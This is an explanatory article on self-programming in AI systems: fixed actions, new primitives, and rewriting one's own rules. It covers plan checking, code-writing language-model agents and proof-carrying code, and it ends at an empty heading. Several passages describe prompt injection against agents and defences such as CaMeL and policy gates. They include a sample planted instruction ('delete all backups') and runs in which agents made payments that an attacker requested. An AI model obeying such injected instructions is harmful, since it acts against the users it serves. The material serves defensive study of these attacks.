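# Levels of self-programming: composing fixed actions, adding new primitives, and changing how programs are made

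## What self-programming is and how its three levels are defined

Self-programming is the ability of a computer system to write programs for itself while it is running. Its designers supply the basic operations and a general method for combining them, and the system works out the details based on the situations it encounters. A planner that combines moves to solve a puzzle is a simple example, while a system that rewrites its own planner is a much more advanced one.

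Thórisson, Nivel and colleagues (2012), in *Approaches and Assumptions of Self-Programming in Achieving Artificial General Intelligence*, graded self-programming by how deeply it changes the system. Their text is the editorial of a journal issue on artificial general intelligence (AGI), the project of building machines that can handle as wide a range of tasks as people do. They argued that a hand-written system is likely to fail in unpredictable ways when its surroundings change, even slightly, in a way its programmers did not foresee. A generally intelligent system would therefore have to alter itself more deeply than ordinary software can. They predicted that a successful one would contain several hundred times as much code written by itself as by its designers.

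The Icelandic Institute for Intelligent Machines (IIIM) had already asked, in the programme for its August 2011 *AGI-11 Workshop*, whether a system should modify its source code or only its data, whether its set of basic operations is constant or variable, and whether its designer can predict the consequences of its behaviour. The editorial's scale largely answers the question about basic operations and includes a claim about predictability.

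### Actions, programs and data

Suppose a small software agent looks after a collection of files. It can do four things: list the files in a folder, copy a file, rename a file and delete a file. Its designers gave it one rule, that at least one copy of every file must remain. Before running a program, the agent checks it against this rule and discards it if it would remove the last copy of a file.

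Real agents are built similarly. Anthropic's memory tool for its language model Claude has six commands, which view, create, edit, extend, delete and rename files. Anthropic instructs developers to make the code that runs these commands reject any path outside one particular folder. Like the file-keeping agent's rule, that limit is outside the part of the system that plans the steps.

An action is a step that a system can execute as a unit when certain conditions hold. For example, a file-keeping agent can copy a file only if the file exists. Actions may take inputs and return outputs, and they have effects in the system and in the world outside it. Thórisson and colleagues require the primitive actions at any given moment to form a finite, constant set of distinct, enumerable members, which they call A. For the file-keeping agent, A = {list, copy, rename, delete}.

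A program is a structure of actions. It can be a plain sequence, but *Behavioral Self-Programming by Reasoning* (Wang, 2011), a forerunner of the editorial by one of its co-authors, also allows steps that run in parallel, depend on a condition or repeat. For example, "Copy every file in this folder to that one, and delete the original wherever the copy succeeded" is a program with a loop and a condition. A program can be a plan with its contingencies, an activity under way, or a record of what the system did. Data are the parts that the system cannot execute, such as the names of the files.

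The same item can change roles. A stored plan, for example, is data while the agent inspects it and becomes executable when the agent runs it, though a single instance cannot play both roles at once without duplication. This distinction matters when building such a system. In the agent described in *Self-Programmed Execution for Language Model Agents* (O'Connor, 2026), the text that a language model produces is also the program that the surrounding software runs, and earlier text stays in view on later turns. Running the whole text again on the next turn would therefore repeat everything the earlier program did, including any deletions. O'Connor's solution, in a dialect of the programming language Lisp, lets only the last expression of a program have outside effects. Once the model appends a new expression, the old one becomes inert data and remains as a record.

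What counts as an action also depends on the level at which a computer is described. The hardware accepts a small, finite set of instructions. At higher levels, running a whole program can count as one action. For example, copying a file is a single step for the agent that manages files but a long run of instructions for the processor. A compiler translates a program from one language into another, so a program at one level is data at another. Thórisson and colleagues call such a level a virtual machine. The words "action" and "program" have a definite meaning only when the virtual machine is specified.

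The choice of level affects how well a system can understand itself. Coarse actions hide internal complexity, and the more they hide, the harder it is for the system to model what its own parts do. The editorial therefore favours a small set of simple primitives, provided there is enough computing power to build everything else from them at the speed the environment demands.

### From a goal to a program

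Self-programming is a process that takes a set of actions and a goal as input and returns a program, composed of those actions, that should satisfy the goal. At design time, the designers provide the principles for creating programs, and at run time the system decides the details based on its experience. A system that assembles a bad program has still programmed itself, because the definition doesn't require the program to succeed.

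Wang describes the role of experience more formally. A system receives percepts from a finite, constant set P and performs actions from a finite, constant set A. A problem S is a segment of its percepts, and the solution R is a segment of its actions. Conventional computing specifies a function, R = F(S), so the same problem always gets the same response. In a self-programming system, the response also depends on what happened before S, and a later response to the same problem may be better because the system has learned in between.

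A system can do all of this without editing its own source code. Wang defines self-programming at the level of behaviour, and considers source-code editing a possible way to achieve it, but often not the most reliable or efficient one. His own system, NARS (the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System), works out what to do by uncertain inference from what it has learned, without a ready-made algorithm for each problem. Its internal workings still follow algorithms, and over its whole life it could be described as a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Wang argues that this describes the system at a different level from the one at which it solves problems.

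The editorial rules out three neighbouring techniques, and the reasons are of unequal strength.

Machine learning in general does not qualify as self-programming, because it often works by adjusting parameters inside an existing program. Even if the result is called a new program, it has not been composed from actions. If the file-keeping agent learned to make its copies after thirty days instead of sixty, for example, it would have adjusted a number. Other cases are less clear. Thórisson and colleagues concede that the learning algorithm C4.5 produces a program for classifying inputs, but they exclude it because it cannot adapt by itself to inputs beyond the limits its programmer set. They do count reinforcement learning as self-programming, with the program being a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each state, although learning a policy can also consist in adjusting numbers. As Tan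 (2026) points out in *Defining AI-Native Systems*, what counts as a parameter is partly a convention. A threshold in a settings file is a parameter but becomes code when written into the compiled program, so the exclusion holds only relative to a stated virtual machine.

Automatic programming, the generation of code from a high-level specification, is also excluded. The specification already defines everything the system will do, and the finished program has to match it, so the process resembles compiling. *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (Monperrus, 2026) describes an experiment in which an existing coding agent wrote a new one from a 926-word specification, and the new agent then successfully wrote itself again from the same specification. By the editorial's criteria, this is still not self-programming, because nothing the agent had experienced changed what the result was supposed to do.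 The distinction depends on whether the system's own history affects the program, not on how abstract the instructions are. Monperrus advises that a specification should describe what an agent does rather than how, and the same could be said of a goal.

The last exclusion is reactive robots. In Rodney Brooks's 1986 subsumption architecture, each behaviour starts when its own condition holds, and the sequence of behaviours emerges from the robot's encounters with its environment. The robot generates no program that it could store or run again. In 2011 Wang had counted behaviour-based robotics as a kind of self-programming, so the editorial, which he co-wrote, narrowed the term.

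Seven families of methods remain. Three of them, in the common forms that the editorial considers, build programs only from basic actions. These are state-space search, where the program is a path from a starting state to a goal; production systems, which form new if-then rules; and reinforcement learning. In the other four, a finished program can serve as an action inside another program. Genetic programming makes new programs by recombining the best earlier ones, and inductive logic programming learns logical rules from positive and negative examples. The other two are evidential reasoning, as in NARS, and "autocatalysis", as in Ikon Flux, an architecture that Nivel and Thórisson, in *Self-Programming*, designed around short programs that rewrite one another.

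### The three levels

Level one is the ability to make programs that use only the primitive actions in A. When the file-keeping agent is asked to move a folder's contents to a backup disk, it lists the files, copies each one and deletes the originals. The designers wrote each of these actions, and the agent only arranged them into a new program.

A level-two system can do this and can also generate new primitives, so A is always finite but changes over time. The file-keeping agent might add "archive", which copies a file to a store and then deletes the original, or "compress", new code that rewrites a file's contents in a shorter form. The four old actions could already archive a file in two steps, but no sequence of them could compress one, because none of them changes a file's contents.

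Current software does this too. *Software Self-Extension with SelfEvolve* (2026) describes a system that looks up each requested function in its store of functions. If the function is missing, the system writes it, tests it in an isolated process and, if the test succeeds, adds it to the store, where it is available without a restart.

Whether a system has reached level two depends on which virtual machine we use to describe it. The agent never leaves level one if we describe it in processor instructions, because even "compress" is an arrangement of existing instructions. But "compress" is a new primitive in the virtual machine where the agent plans, since programs there can now include a step that was unavailable before.

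Level three adds the ability to change the principles by which the other two levels operate. Thórisson and colleagues call this meta-programming, and it can include replacing some or all of the programs that the designers provided. The file-keeping agent would reach this level by rewriting the rule it uses to check its programs. For instance, if the rule requires a copy of every file, the agent could change it so that a compressed version counts. A program that copies a file, compresses the copy and deletes the original would now pass, as would any later program that relies on the same change.

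Programs also govern making new primitives and changing principles, which raises the question of what governs those programs. According to the editorial, a system may program itself on more than one level, but the regress stops somewhere. Other writers divide the subject differently. Tan divides it by who has the authority to revise which decisions, and Koch (2026), in *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?*, by which part of the system's organisation changes.

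### Flexibility against stability

Thórisson and colleagues claim that the more of these levels a system involves, the more flexible it will be, but also the less stable and harder to analyse.

They support this by arguing that self-programming needs a further program to guide it, and that a system able to change itself has more ways to perform badly. Without a powerful set of guiding principles, it will reach its goal no faster than any other program, and quite possibly more slowly. Goertzel (2011), in *Self-Programming = Learning about Intelligence-Critical System Features*, likewise notes that self-programming can lower a system's intelligence. The file-keeping agent illustrates the point about analysis. At level one, its designers know every step that can occur, though not the order. At level two, they may meet steps they have never seen, and at level three, they can no longer assume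 that the agent is still using the check they wrote.

Still, this argument rests on plausibility. The editorial offers no experiment or proof and does not explain how to measure flexibility or stability. There is also some reason to doubt that stability declines evenly from level to level. Wang writes that NARS gives up the predictability and repeatability of conventional computing in exchange for autonomy, flexibility and adaptability, even though he treats its set of actions as constant. Much of the loss may therefore occur at level one, as soon as experience shapes the program.

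"Stable" is also ambiguous, since it can mean that the system's make-up stays the same or that its performance holds up. A hand-written system that never changes is perfectly stable in the first sense, but the editorial predicts that it will fail when its surroundings shift. The claim is close to true by definition if it concerns make-up, because each level lets more of the system change. If it concerns performance, it could be false for a given system in a given environment, depending on how the system builds its programs and what it checks before running them.

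## Level one: programs built from a fixed set of actions

A level-one system needs a description of what each action does, called an action model, before it can combine its actions. The model lists the action's preconditions, which must hold before the action can run, and its effects, which are what the action makes true or false. With a model of every action in A, the system can predict the result of a sequence of actions without running it.

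### Composing a program

Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, analysed a simple version of this process. It builds on STRIPS, a planning language from 1971, and describes the world with a finite list of conditions, each either true or false. A state S is the set of conditions that are true at a given moment. If an action's preconditions hold in S, running the action produces the state

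(S ∪ T) \ F

where T is the set of conditions that the action makes true and F is the set that it makes false. To find the result of a sequence, we apply this formula to one action after another. The sequence is a plan if it leads from the initial state to a state in which the goal holds.

Suppose the file-keeping agent has to move one report to a backup disk. Three conditions are enough to describe the task: "listed" (the agent has found the report), "original" (the report is in its folder) and "backup" (a copy is on the backup disk). At the start, only "original" is true. The goal is for "backup" to be true and "original" false.

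| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| list | none | "listed" becomes true |
| copy | "listed", "original" | "backup" becomes true |
| delete | "listed", "original" | "original" becomes false |
| rename | "listed", "original" | none on these three conditions |

The agent can now search forward from the start. Only "list" does anything at first, because the other actions require the agent to have found the report. After that, it can copy, rename or delete. The agent's rule forbids deleting at this point, and doing so would be a dead end because no action in A can restore a deleted file. If the agent copies the report, it can then reach the goal with "delete", so the resulting program is list, copy, delete.

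Trying every possible sequence would take much longer. If we ignore arguments, such as which file to copy, four actions give 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 + 4,096 = 5,460 sequences of up to six steps. If we count arguments, and the agent can copy, rename or delete any of ten files in the folder, it has 31 possible steps instead of four, and about 917 million sequences of up to six. Every action added to A raises the number further.

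Thórisson and colleagues note that a system could, in principle, list every program built from the actions in A and choose the best. Wang objects that an exhaustive search usually leads to a combinatorial explosion, because the system may have to reach its goal through a series of intermediate goals. NARS instead selects candidates at random, with higher probability for those that are simple, well supported, useful in the past or relevant to recent experience.

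A planner can also save work by keeping track of states instead of sequences. In the example, there are 84 sequences of up to three steps, but they pass through only five states. This helps less as tasks grow, because each added condition can double the number of states. Ten files with three conditions each can have more than a billion states.

### Programs written by language models

In many current systems, a language model writes the program directly. The developers supply a fixed set of tools, which are functions the model can call to act, each with a description. In the older arrangement, the model requests one tool call in a structured data format (JSON), receives the result and then chooses the next call. Anthropic points out that every such call requires a full run of the model, and that intermediate results accumulate in the text it has to process. Alternatively, the model can write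 a short program that calls several tools. In Anthropic's version, the developer decides which tools belong to A by marking the ones such programs may call.

*The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) compares models that call tools through JSON with models that call them by writing code. For example, to find the circumference of one shape and the area of another, a model using JSON makes two separate requests, while a model writing code puts both calls in one script. On 309 tasks from BFCL v4, a benchmark for tool use, code did at least as well as JSON for 11 of the 14 models, with gains of up to 10.6 percentage points. The other three scored about 20 to 27 points lower with code, mainly because they wrote line breaks incorrectly and their scripts didn't run. The tools only recorded the calls, so the test measured whether the models chose the right calls, not whether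 their programs could handle real results.

Rai (2026), in *Beyond Plain MCP*, tested programs that had to handle results. The three models had 42 tools for simulated services such as billing, calendars and customer support, and Rai judged success by inspecting the final state of those services. When the models wrote code, they processed 70% to 90% less text. In a further test, Rai removed the descriptions of what each tool returns.

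| Model | Single calls | Code | Code without return descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85.7% | 99.2% | 97.5% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 86.6% | 89.1% | 66.4% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 36.1% | 55.5% | 16.0% |

Chance could explain Gemma's small gain from code, but not its loss without the descriptions. A description of what a tool returns is part of the tool's action model, and without it, two of the three models did worse with code than with single calls. This makes sense because a model making single calls can see each result before it continues, while a model writing a script has to anticipate the result's form.

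Programs can also respond to events as they run. In *Fewer Tokens, Better Action*, Si, Bi and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra control simulated robots through fixed primitives for moving, gripping and perceiving. The model succeeded in 71.7% of 700 task instances when it wrote Python programs over these primitives, and in 63.1% when it called them one at a time. A program could check whether a grasp had worked and try again without running the model again. Still, 36 instances were solvable only with single calls, compared with 96 only with code. The model could define helper functions during a task, but these were built from the same primitives, and the system kept no memory between tasks.

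### Finding a plan and checking one

Bylander proved that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete. This means a computer can solve the problem with memory that grows only polynomially with the problem's size, and that it is at least as hard as any other problem with this property. Nobody knows a method that solves all such problems in polynomial time, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

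The proof first limits how long a plan needs to be. With n conditions, there are 2ⁿ possible states, so the shortest plan has fewer than 2ⁿ steps. Any longer plan would visit some state twice, and the planner could remove the steps between the two visits. To decide whether a plan of a given length connects two states, an algorithm can try each possible state as a midpoint and check each half of the plan in the same way, halving again each time. It needs to store only about n states at once, although it may take an extremely long time.

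The other half shows that planning can imitate any computation with limited memory. Bylander used conditions to record the symbol at each position on a Turing machine's tape, along with the machine's position and internal state. Three actions reproduce each step: one gathers the current information into a single condition, one changes the symbol, and one moves to the next position. A plan exists exactly when the machine accepts its input. Each action has at most two preconditions and two effects, so planning can be hard even when the actions are simple.

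Some restrictions make planning easy. If every action has a single effect and no precondition requires a condition to be false, a planner can find a plan in polynomial time. It only needs to consider plans that first make conditions true and then make conditions false. The four models in the file-keeping example meet these restrictions, and the resulting recipe is a sensible way to move files: list and copy everything, then delete the originals. A fuller model of "rename" would break the single-effect restriction, because renaming removes one name and creates another. The agent's task might still be easy, but this result would no longer guarantee it.

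The exact boundary between easier and harder planning problems is still uncertain. *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS^1_1* (Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues, 2026) studies actions with one precondition and one effect. Planning with them is NP-hard, which makes a fast general method unlikely, but nobody has settled whether it is as hard as planning in general. For problems with only six conditions, a computer took about two weeks to prove that no shortest plan has more than 39 steps.

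These are worst-case results, and planners often do well in practice. *Structure and Complexity in Planning with Unary Operators* (2011) cites Bylander's explanation that successful planners rely on analysis and algorithms specific to their domain.

Checking a given plan is much easier than finding one. The checker starts from the initial state, confirms that the next action's preconditions hold, applies its effects, and repeats until the plan ends. *A Logic Programming Approach to Knowledge-State Planning* proves that checking a sequence of state transitions this way takes polynomial time. But the time depends on the plan's length, and some problems might have only extremely long plans.

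The file-keeping agent can check its rule in the same pass. After "list" there is one copy of the report, after "copy" there are two, and after "delete" there is one, so the program passes. If the agent left out "copy", the count would fall to zero and the checker would reject the program. A program with a condition but no loop needs one pass for each route through it. Because A is fixed, the designers can write and examine the four action models once, then use them to check programs they have never seen.

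An unreliable planner can be useful if a reliable checker tests its plans. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, gave language models 360 new planning tasks and checked every answer with a validation program, VAL. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks, compared with 234 for the best conventional planner in the study. When the researchers replaced all meaningful names with random strings, it still solved 231. Language models may produce invalid plans or fail to find a plan when one exists, and VAL only helps with the first problem, by rejecting invalid plans. The models also needed far more computing power than the conventional planners, which ran on a single processor core.

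### Loops and the limits of checking

A program with a loop can sometimes still be checked. If it copies each of ten files and then deletes the original, the checker can treat it as a plan of twenty steps. The checker can also prove that any single pass through the loop preserves the rule, which means that any number of passes will too.

The difficulty comes with unrestricted loops and memory, which let a program carry out any computation. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, is about properties of a program's behaviour, not its text. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no general procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has the property.

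Suppose the file-keeping agent had a perfect checker for its rule. For any computation that touches no files, we could write a program that runs the computation and then deletes the last copy of the report. This program breaks the rule if and only if the computation ends, so the checker could determine whether any given computation ends. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can do this.

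Real computers have finite memory, so checking every state is possible in principle, but there are far too many states to do this in practice. Rice's theorem also allows checkers that approve only programs they can prove safe, though these checkers must refuse some harmless programs.

How hard a system is to analyse depends on its programming language as well as its level, which complicates the claim by Thórisson and colleagues that each further level makes a system harder to analyse. The file-keeping agent's programs are easy to check if it writes only short plans without loops. If it writes unrestricted code using the same four actions, it is still at level one, but no general checker exists for its programs.

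### Restricted languages and checked calls

One remedy is to limit what programs can express. Linux, for example, lets users load small programs into the core of the operating system through a mechanism called eBPF. An error there could crash the whole machine, so a verifier checks each program before it runs. The verifier follows the possible paths through the program and tracks the values each variable could hold. It rejects programs that might access memory they shouldn't and programs it can't show will end. At first it accepted no loops, but since 2019 it has accepted loops it can show are bounded. It still rejects some safe programs, which programmers then have to rewrite.

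The file-keeping agent could use a language whose only loop is "for each file in this listing". Every program would then end, and the language could still express all the tasks described so far.

Another remedy is to check each action just before it happens. The checker then has to judge only the next call, rather than predict everything the program might do. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, works this way. It is meant to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material an agent reads, such as an email or a web page.

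*Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) describes a system in which one language model receives the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. A second model handles untrusted material and must return what it extracts in a prescribed format. Every value carries a label that records where it came from and who may use it, and the interpreter checks these labels against a policy before each tool call. If a document in the agent's folder contained the words "delete all backups", those words would reach only the second model and could not add a deletion to the plan.

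CaMeL's Python is still hard to analyse in advance, because the types of values can change and errors can redirect the program. Tallam and Miller propose a stricter language with bounded loops, simple conditions and no way for a program to inspect or rewrite itself, but they leave building it to future work. Such a language would also block one route to level three, since a program could not change its own code.

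These checks can prevent a system from completing legitimate tasks. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) reports that, in the main configuration, an agent completed 77% of tasks with CaMeL and 84% without it. Across six model configurations, the loss ranged from 3 to 32 percentage points. Some loss is likely with any policy of this kind. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) considers a policy that treats a tool call as safe if the model generated it from trusted inputs. This policy would also block a harmless call that depends on something the agent read in an untrusted email.

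Yu and colleagues at the company Corners built their own gate, which turns a written policy into rules for tool calls. They tested it on the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. The gate reduced the attack success rate from 46.5% to 0%. Without attacks, it lowered the share of completed tasks from 79.2% to 70.8%, but there were only 16 tasks, so this difference could be due to chance. In one task, the user asked the agent to pay a bill, but the recipient's account number appeared only in the bill. The gate blocked the payment because it could not distinguish this account from one that an attacker had inserted.

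A gate can also help an agent do its work. On a set of airline customer-service tasks, a gate cut the share of state-changing calls that broke the policy from 66.3% to 2.6%, and the agent succeeded more consistently over repeated trials. How much a gate hinders an agent therefore depends on the task, particularly on whether the agent must act on information it finds along the way.

The rules also need to be checked. Yu and colleagues used a language model to extract rules from the airline's written policy, and their verifier repaired or rejected about 37% of the candidates. One rule required the agent to authenticate the user before any action. It blocked every tool, including the two the agent needed to authenticate anyone, so no conversation could proceed.

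Checking calls one at a time can also leave a task half finished. If the gate stops the file-keeping agent halfway through moving a folder, some files will be on the backup disk and others will still be in their old place. A check of the whole program could have rejected it before it moved any files.

### Harmful combinations and faulty models

Actions that are harmless individually can be harmful together. Suppose two disks each hold a copy of the report. Deleting either copy is harmless because the other remains, but deleting both destroys the report. A checker that compares each deletion with the starting state would approve both, so it has to update the state after every step, as in the check described earlier. The same problem arises if two programs run at once, because each may pass its own check by relying on the copy that the other is about to delete.

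Even a correct check covers only the harms its rule describes. The file-keeping agent could copy a large file thousands of times and fill the disk, which would stop other software from working. Every file would still have at least one copy, so the program would pass. Yu and colleagues observed a similar gap in their banking tests. In 8 of 288 attacked runs, the agent made a payment the attacker had requested, but sent it to someone the user had paid before. The gate allowed these payments because the policy permitted payments to known recipients.

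A proof about a program also depends on the accuracy of the action models it uses. Suppose the backup disk is full, and "copy" creates an empty file but reports success. According to the model of "copy", "backup" is now true, so the check approves deleting the original. Every step of the reasoning is valid, but the agent destroys the only good copy and breaks its rule.

Wang expects such mistakes because a system usually doesn't know all the preconditions and effects of its operations. NARS revises its uncertain beliefs about an action as evidence arrives, so it can learn from a failed copy. But conclusions drawn from those beliefs don't prove that the next program will be safe.

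A program can also test the effects of its actions while it runs. In one task that Si and colleagues set, the robot dropped a coffee pot. The model's program used measurements of the lid to work out the pot's position, turned the pot upright and placed it on the burner. It could do this because the robot had primitives for observing the results of its movements.

The file-keeping agent has no such action for the contents of a file. It can list the backup disk after copying, but if the listing shows only names, an empty copy of the report looks the same as a complete one. No program built from list, copy, rename and delete can tell them apart, so the agent would need a fifth action that compares the contents of two files.

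## Level two: what a new primitive adds and how it can be checked

An action that compares two files would let the file-keeping agent notice an empty copy before deleting the original. The agent would be at level two if it wrote this action itself at run time, but still at level one, with a larger A, if the designers wrote it.

Thórisson and colleagues put any system that also generates new primitives at level two, whatever those primitives do. But some only name something the system could already do, while others add new abilities. "Archive" is definable, meaning that a program built from the existing actions could replace it everywhere. "Compress" and "compare" are non-definable, because no such program has the same effect.

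### Definable and non-definable primitives

To remove "archive" from a program, we replace each use of it with its definition:

archive(f) → copy(f, store); delete(f)

The expanded program ends in the same state, so "archive" does not let the agent reach any new states. Every guarantee that holds for all programs over the old actions also holds for programs that use "archive". The agent's checker can expand "archive" and then count copies as before.

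This only works if "archive" runs by calling "copy" and "delete", as its definition says. If the agent implements it with separate code that writes directly to the disk, a gate on "copy" and "delete" won't cover those writes.

Primitives can also build on one another, and Thórisson and colleagues ask whether such definitions may form closed loops. If "archive" used "tidy" and "tidy" used "archive", expanding either one into old actions would never end. Without loops the expansion always ends, but it can be long. If the first primitive consists of two old actions and each later one uses the previous one twice, the tenth expands into 1,024 old actions.

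*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) defines a small formal language for agents that call language models, and proves a theorem about information flow, or which inputs can influence which outputs. Every program in the language inherits the theorem's guarantee, including agents that generate and run their own code. The language's basic operations include copying and clearing a conversation with a model. An arrangement like CaMeL's, in which a separate model reads untrusted material, is an ordinary program built from these operations, so it needs no new proof of isolation. The guarantee is probabilistic, and it doesn't cover what someone could learn from whether a program ends.

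To show that a new primitive cannot be defined from the old actions, we can look for a property that every old action preserves and the new one breaks. In this example, the property is that every file on the disk has the same contents as some file that existed at the start. Each of the agent's four actions preserves this property, so programs of any length built from them do too. "Compress" produces contents that no file had before, so no such program can replace it.

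"Compare" changes no files, but it gives the agent new information. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) proves that if two situations look identical to a system but require different answers, no rule can give the right answer in both. An additional observation helps only if it differs between the two situations. "Compare" provides such an observation because its result differs between a complete copy and an empty one.

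### When a language can do without an addition

When programmers extend a programming language, they also face the question of what the new construct adds. In *On the Expressive Power of Programming Languages*, Matthias Felleisen (1991) looked at how much of a program we have to rewrite to remove the construct. He pointed out that comparing what languages can compute doesn't help, because most of them can compute the same functions.

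In his definition, a construct is eliminable if a computable translation can remove it from every program, leave all the old constructs in place, and produce a program that terminates if and only if the original does. It is macro-eliminable if the translation also replaces each use with a fixed template, filled in with that use's translated parts. For example, "repeat s until e" becomes "s; while not e do s". "Archive" is also macro-eliminable, with the template "copy _ to the store; delete _".

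Felleisen also found a way to prove that a construct is not macro-eliminable. Two fragments of code are equivalent if swapping one for the other never affects whether the surrounding program terminates. If adding a construct makes two equivalent fragments no longer equivalent, no template can replace that construct. Otherwise, we could take a program that terminates with only one of the fragments and use the template to translate it into the old language. The translated program would also terminate with only that fragment, which contradicts their equivalence in the old language.

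Assignment, which lets a program change the value of a variable, is an example. Suppose a program calls f(0), ignores the result and calls f(0) again. In the purely functional language that Felleisen starts from, a single call has the same effect. With assignment, f can redefine itself during the first call so that the second never ends. This test can't show that a construct is eliminable, because some constructs break no old equivalences and still have no template.

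Adding "compare" also lets the file-keeping agent's programs distinguish situations that they couldn't before. Suppose the agent can copy either of two drafts to the backup disk under the name "latest". If listings show only names, programs built from the old actions can't behave differently depending on which draft the agent copied, but a program that uses "compare" can. A routine that treated the two drafts as interchangeable may therefore stop being correct, even though nobody changed it.

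This partly supports the editorial's claim that each level makes a system harder to analyse, but only for non-definable primitives. Even those can make some programs easier to follow. Felleisen describes a procedure that handles transactions and counts them. Assignment lets the procedure keep the count itself. Otherwise, code throughout the program has to maintain the count, and a reader has to inspect all of that code to check it. From examples like this one, he conjectured that more expressive languages generally reduce such repetition.

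### When the old actions can already compute everything

Unrestricted loops and memory alone wouldn't make "compress" definable, because the agent's programs still couldn't read or write inside a file. If the designers also added actions that read and write single bytes, the programs could carry out any computation on a file's contents, so A would be Turing-complete with respect to those contents. "Compress" would then be definable, and so would any other primitive that only computes new contents from old ones.

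In this case, new primitives can still change how fast a program runs and how long it is. "Compress" may run much faster as compiled code than as a long program of single-byte steps. Shorter programs can also be easier to find. With the four old actions, moving the report took three steps, and there are 64 three-step sequences. With "archive" it takes two steps, and five actions give only 25 two-step sequences. But if a task needs three steps and "archive" doesn't help, the agent has 125 sequences to consider instead of 64.

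Lu proves a similar result for systems that revise themselves. Suppose a system has access to a resource R, such as a database. Let C(R) be the class of yes-or-no tasks that some program with access to R answers correctly for every input. The system may rewrite the code that solves tasks, the tests it uses to evaluate that code, and the procedure that proposes improvements. If a program with access to R can carry out every revision, any task that the whole process decides is still in C(R).

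The proof treats the system's entire state, including its own code, as data. A single fixed program can store this data, carry out one revision after another and then run the resulting solver. Rewriting the improvement procedure is another change to the data, so the fixed program decides the same task using the same resource. The result holds for any number of revisions and covers level three as well as level two.

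Lu's example of improvement within C(R) is a system that stores the answers to more and more questions. The set of questions it answers quickly can grow forever, but a slower program could already answer all of them.

Access to an outside resource E can extend what a system can decide, up to what programs can decide with R and E together. An agent can then answer questions by forwarding them to E, without any improvement to its own code. Calling a fixed language model with a time limit does not extend what the system can decide, because the model's output is computable. Retrieval or a human teacher might, depending on the information they provide.

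An agent may need a small amount of outside information even when the computation is trivial. Suppose a user has privately decided which of two drafts to keep, and nothing the agent can observe depends on that decision. The agent can learn the decision from one truthful message, but not by writing new code.

Lu's paper is a preprint, and its computer-checked proofs cover only some of its results. But the theorem about self-revision follows from a standard simulation argument. The theorem allows unlimited time and memory, so it does not limit how much a system can improve in practice, as Lu emphasises. It also concerns answers rather than effects in the world.

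A program can affect the world only through the actions available to it. If none of the agent's actions can send data over a network, no program it composes from them can send an email. Adding an action that opens a network connection removes that limit, even if the action is only one line of code. The designers of a level-two system should therefore focus mainly on primitives that add new effectors, permissions or sources of information, and less on how much code the system has written.

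### Contracts

The checker could expand "archive" every time a program uses it, but verifying a contract once is easier. A contract consists of a precondition, which must hold before the primitive runs, and a postcondition, which the primitive guarantees afterwards.

We can derive the contract for "archive" from the action models of "copy" and "delete". Suppose the store is on the backup disk, and "listed" and "original" are both true. "Copy" makes "backup" true and leaves the other two conditions alone, so "delete" can run. "Delete" then makes "original" false. The contract is therefore:

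- **Precondition:** "listed" and "original" are true.
- **Postcondition:** "backup" is true, "original" is false, and nothing else has changed.

This contract has the same form as an action model, so the agent can plan with "archive" as if it were a fifth built-in action. In the chain of ten primitives described earlier, the checker could verify ten short contracts, each relying on the one before, instead of working through 1,024 steps. The contract must include the words "nothing else has changed" because, without them, a version of "archive" that also emptied another folder would satisfy it.

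The contract also depends on the models of the old actions, so the proof about "archive" would not hold either if a full backup disk left an empty copy. A test after "archive" finishes could detect the empty file, but the original would already be deleted. The agent has to compare the two files inside "archive", after copying the original and before deleting it.

Language-model agents reuse skills, which are packages of instructions and often code, and developers now attach contracts to them. *SkillOps* (2026) represents each skill by its precondition, its operation, its output, a validator that checks the output, and its known ways of failing. A skill without a validator has a "validation gap". A validator can show that one run went well, but this doesn't prove that every run will.

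Good contracts are also hard to write. *Harnessing Agent Skills* (2026) warns that weak criteria give little assurance, while rigid ones may reject valid behaviour. The contracts and validators need maintenance, and users have to trust them.

### Proof-carrying code

The generator, the part of a level-two system that proposes new primitives, may be unreliable. George Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) showed how a computer can safely run code from a source it does not trust. The code's producer must supply a proof that the code is safe, and the computer checks the proof before running it.

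The receiving side first publishes a safety policy that states which operations are allowed, when they are safe, and what must be true when the code starts and finishes. The producer then writes the code and gives each loop an invariant, a statement that remains true every time the loop repeats. For a loop that archives every file in a folder, an invariant could be that each file is still in the folder or has a copy in the store.

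A standard procedure then turns the code, the invariants and the policy into a logical formula. If the formula is true, the code follows the policy. The producer must prove the formula. The receiver regenerates the formula from the code it received, so the producer cannot substitute a proof of something else. The receiver checks each step of the proof, and if every step is valid, the code can run any number of times without further safety checks.

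If someone tampers with the code or the proof, either the check fails or the code still follows the policy. The receiver has to trust the policy, the procedure that generates the formula, and the proof checker, but not the producer. In Necula's system, a simple version of the checker's core took only a couple of pages of code.

Necula tested the method on small programs that select network packets inside an operating system, the same job eBPF's predecessor was designed for. eBPF's verifier has to establish that a program is safe without being given a proof, while a proof checker only has to check a proof that someone else has found. Both avoid the limit set by Rice's theorem by rejecting some harmless programs.

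Finding the proofs was the difficult part, especially because someone had to supply suitable loop invariants. Necula doubted that his method of producing proofs would scale to programs of realistic size, and suggested that compilers generate the proofs along with the code.

In a level-two system, the generator is the producer, and the part that admits new primitives is the receiver. Since both belong to the same system, the designers have to prevent the generator from changing the policy or the checker.

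### Proofs about tools written by language models

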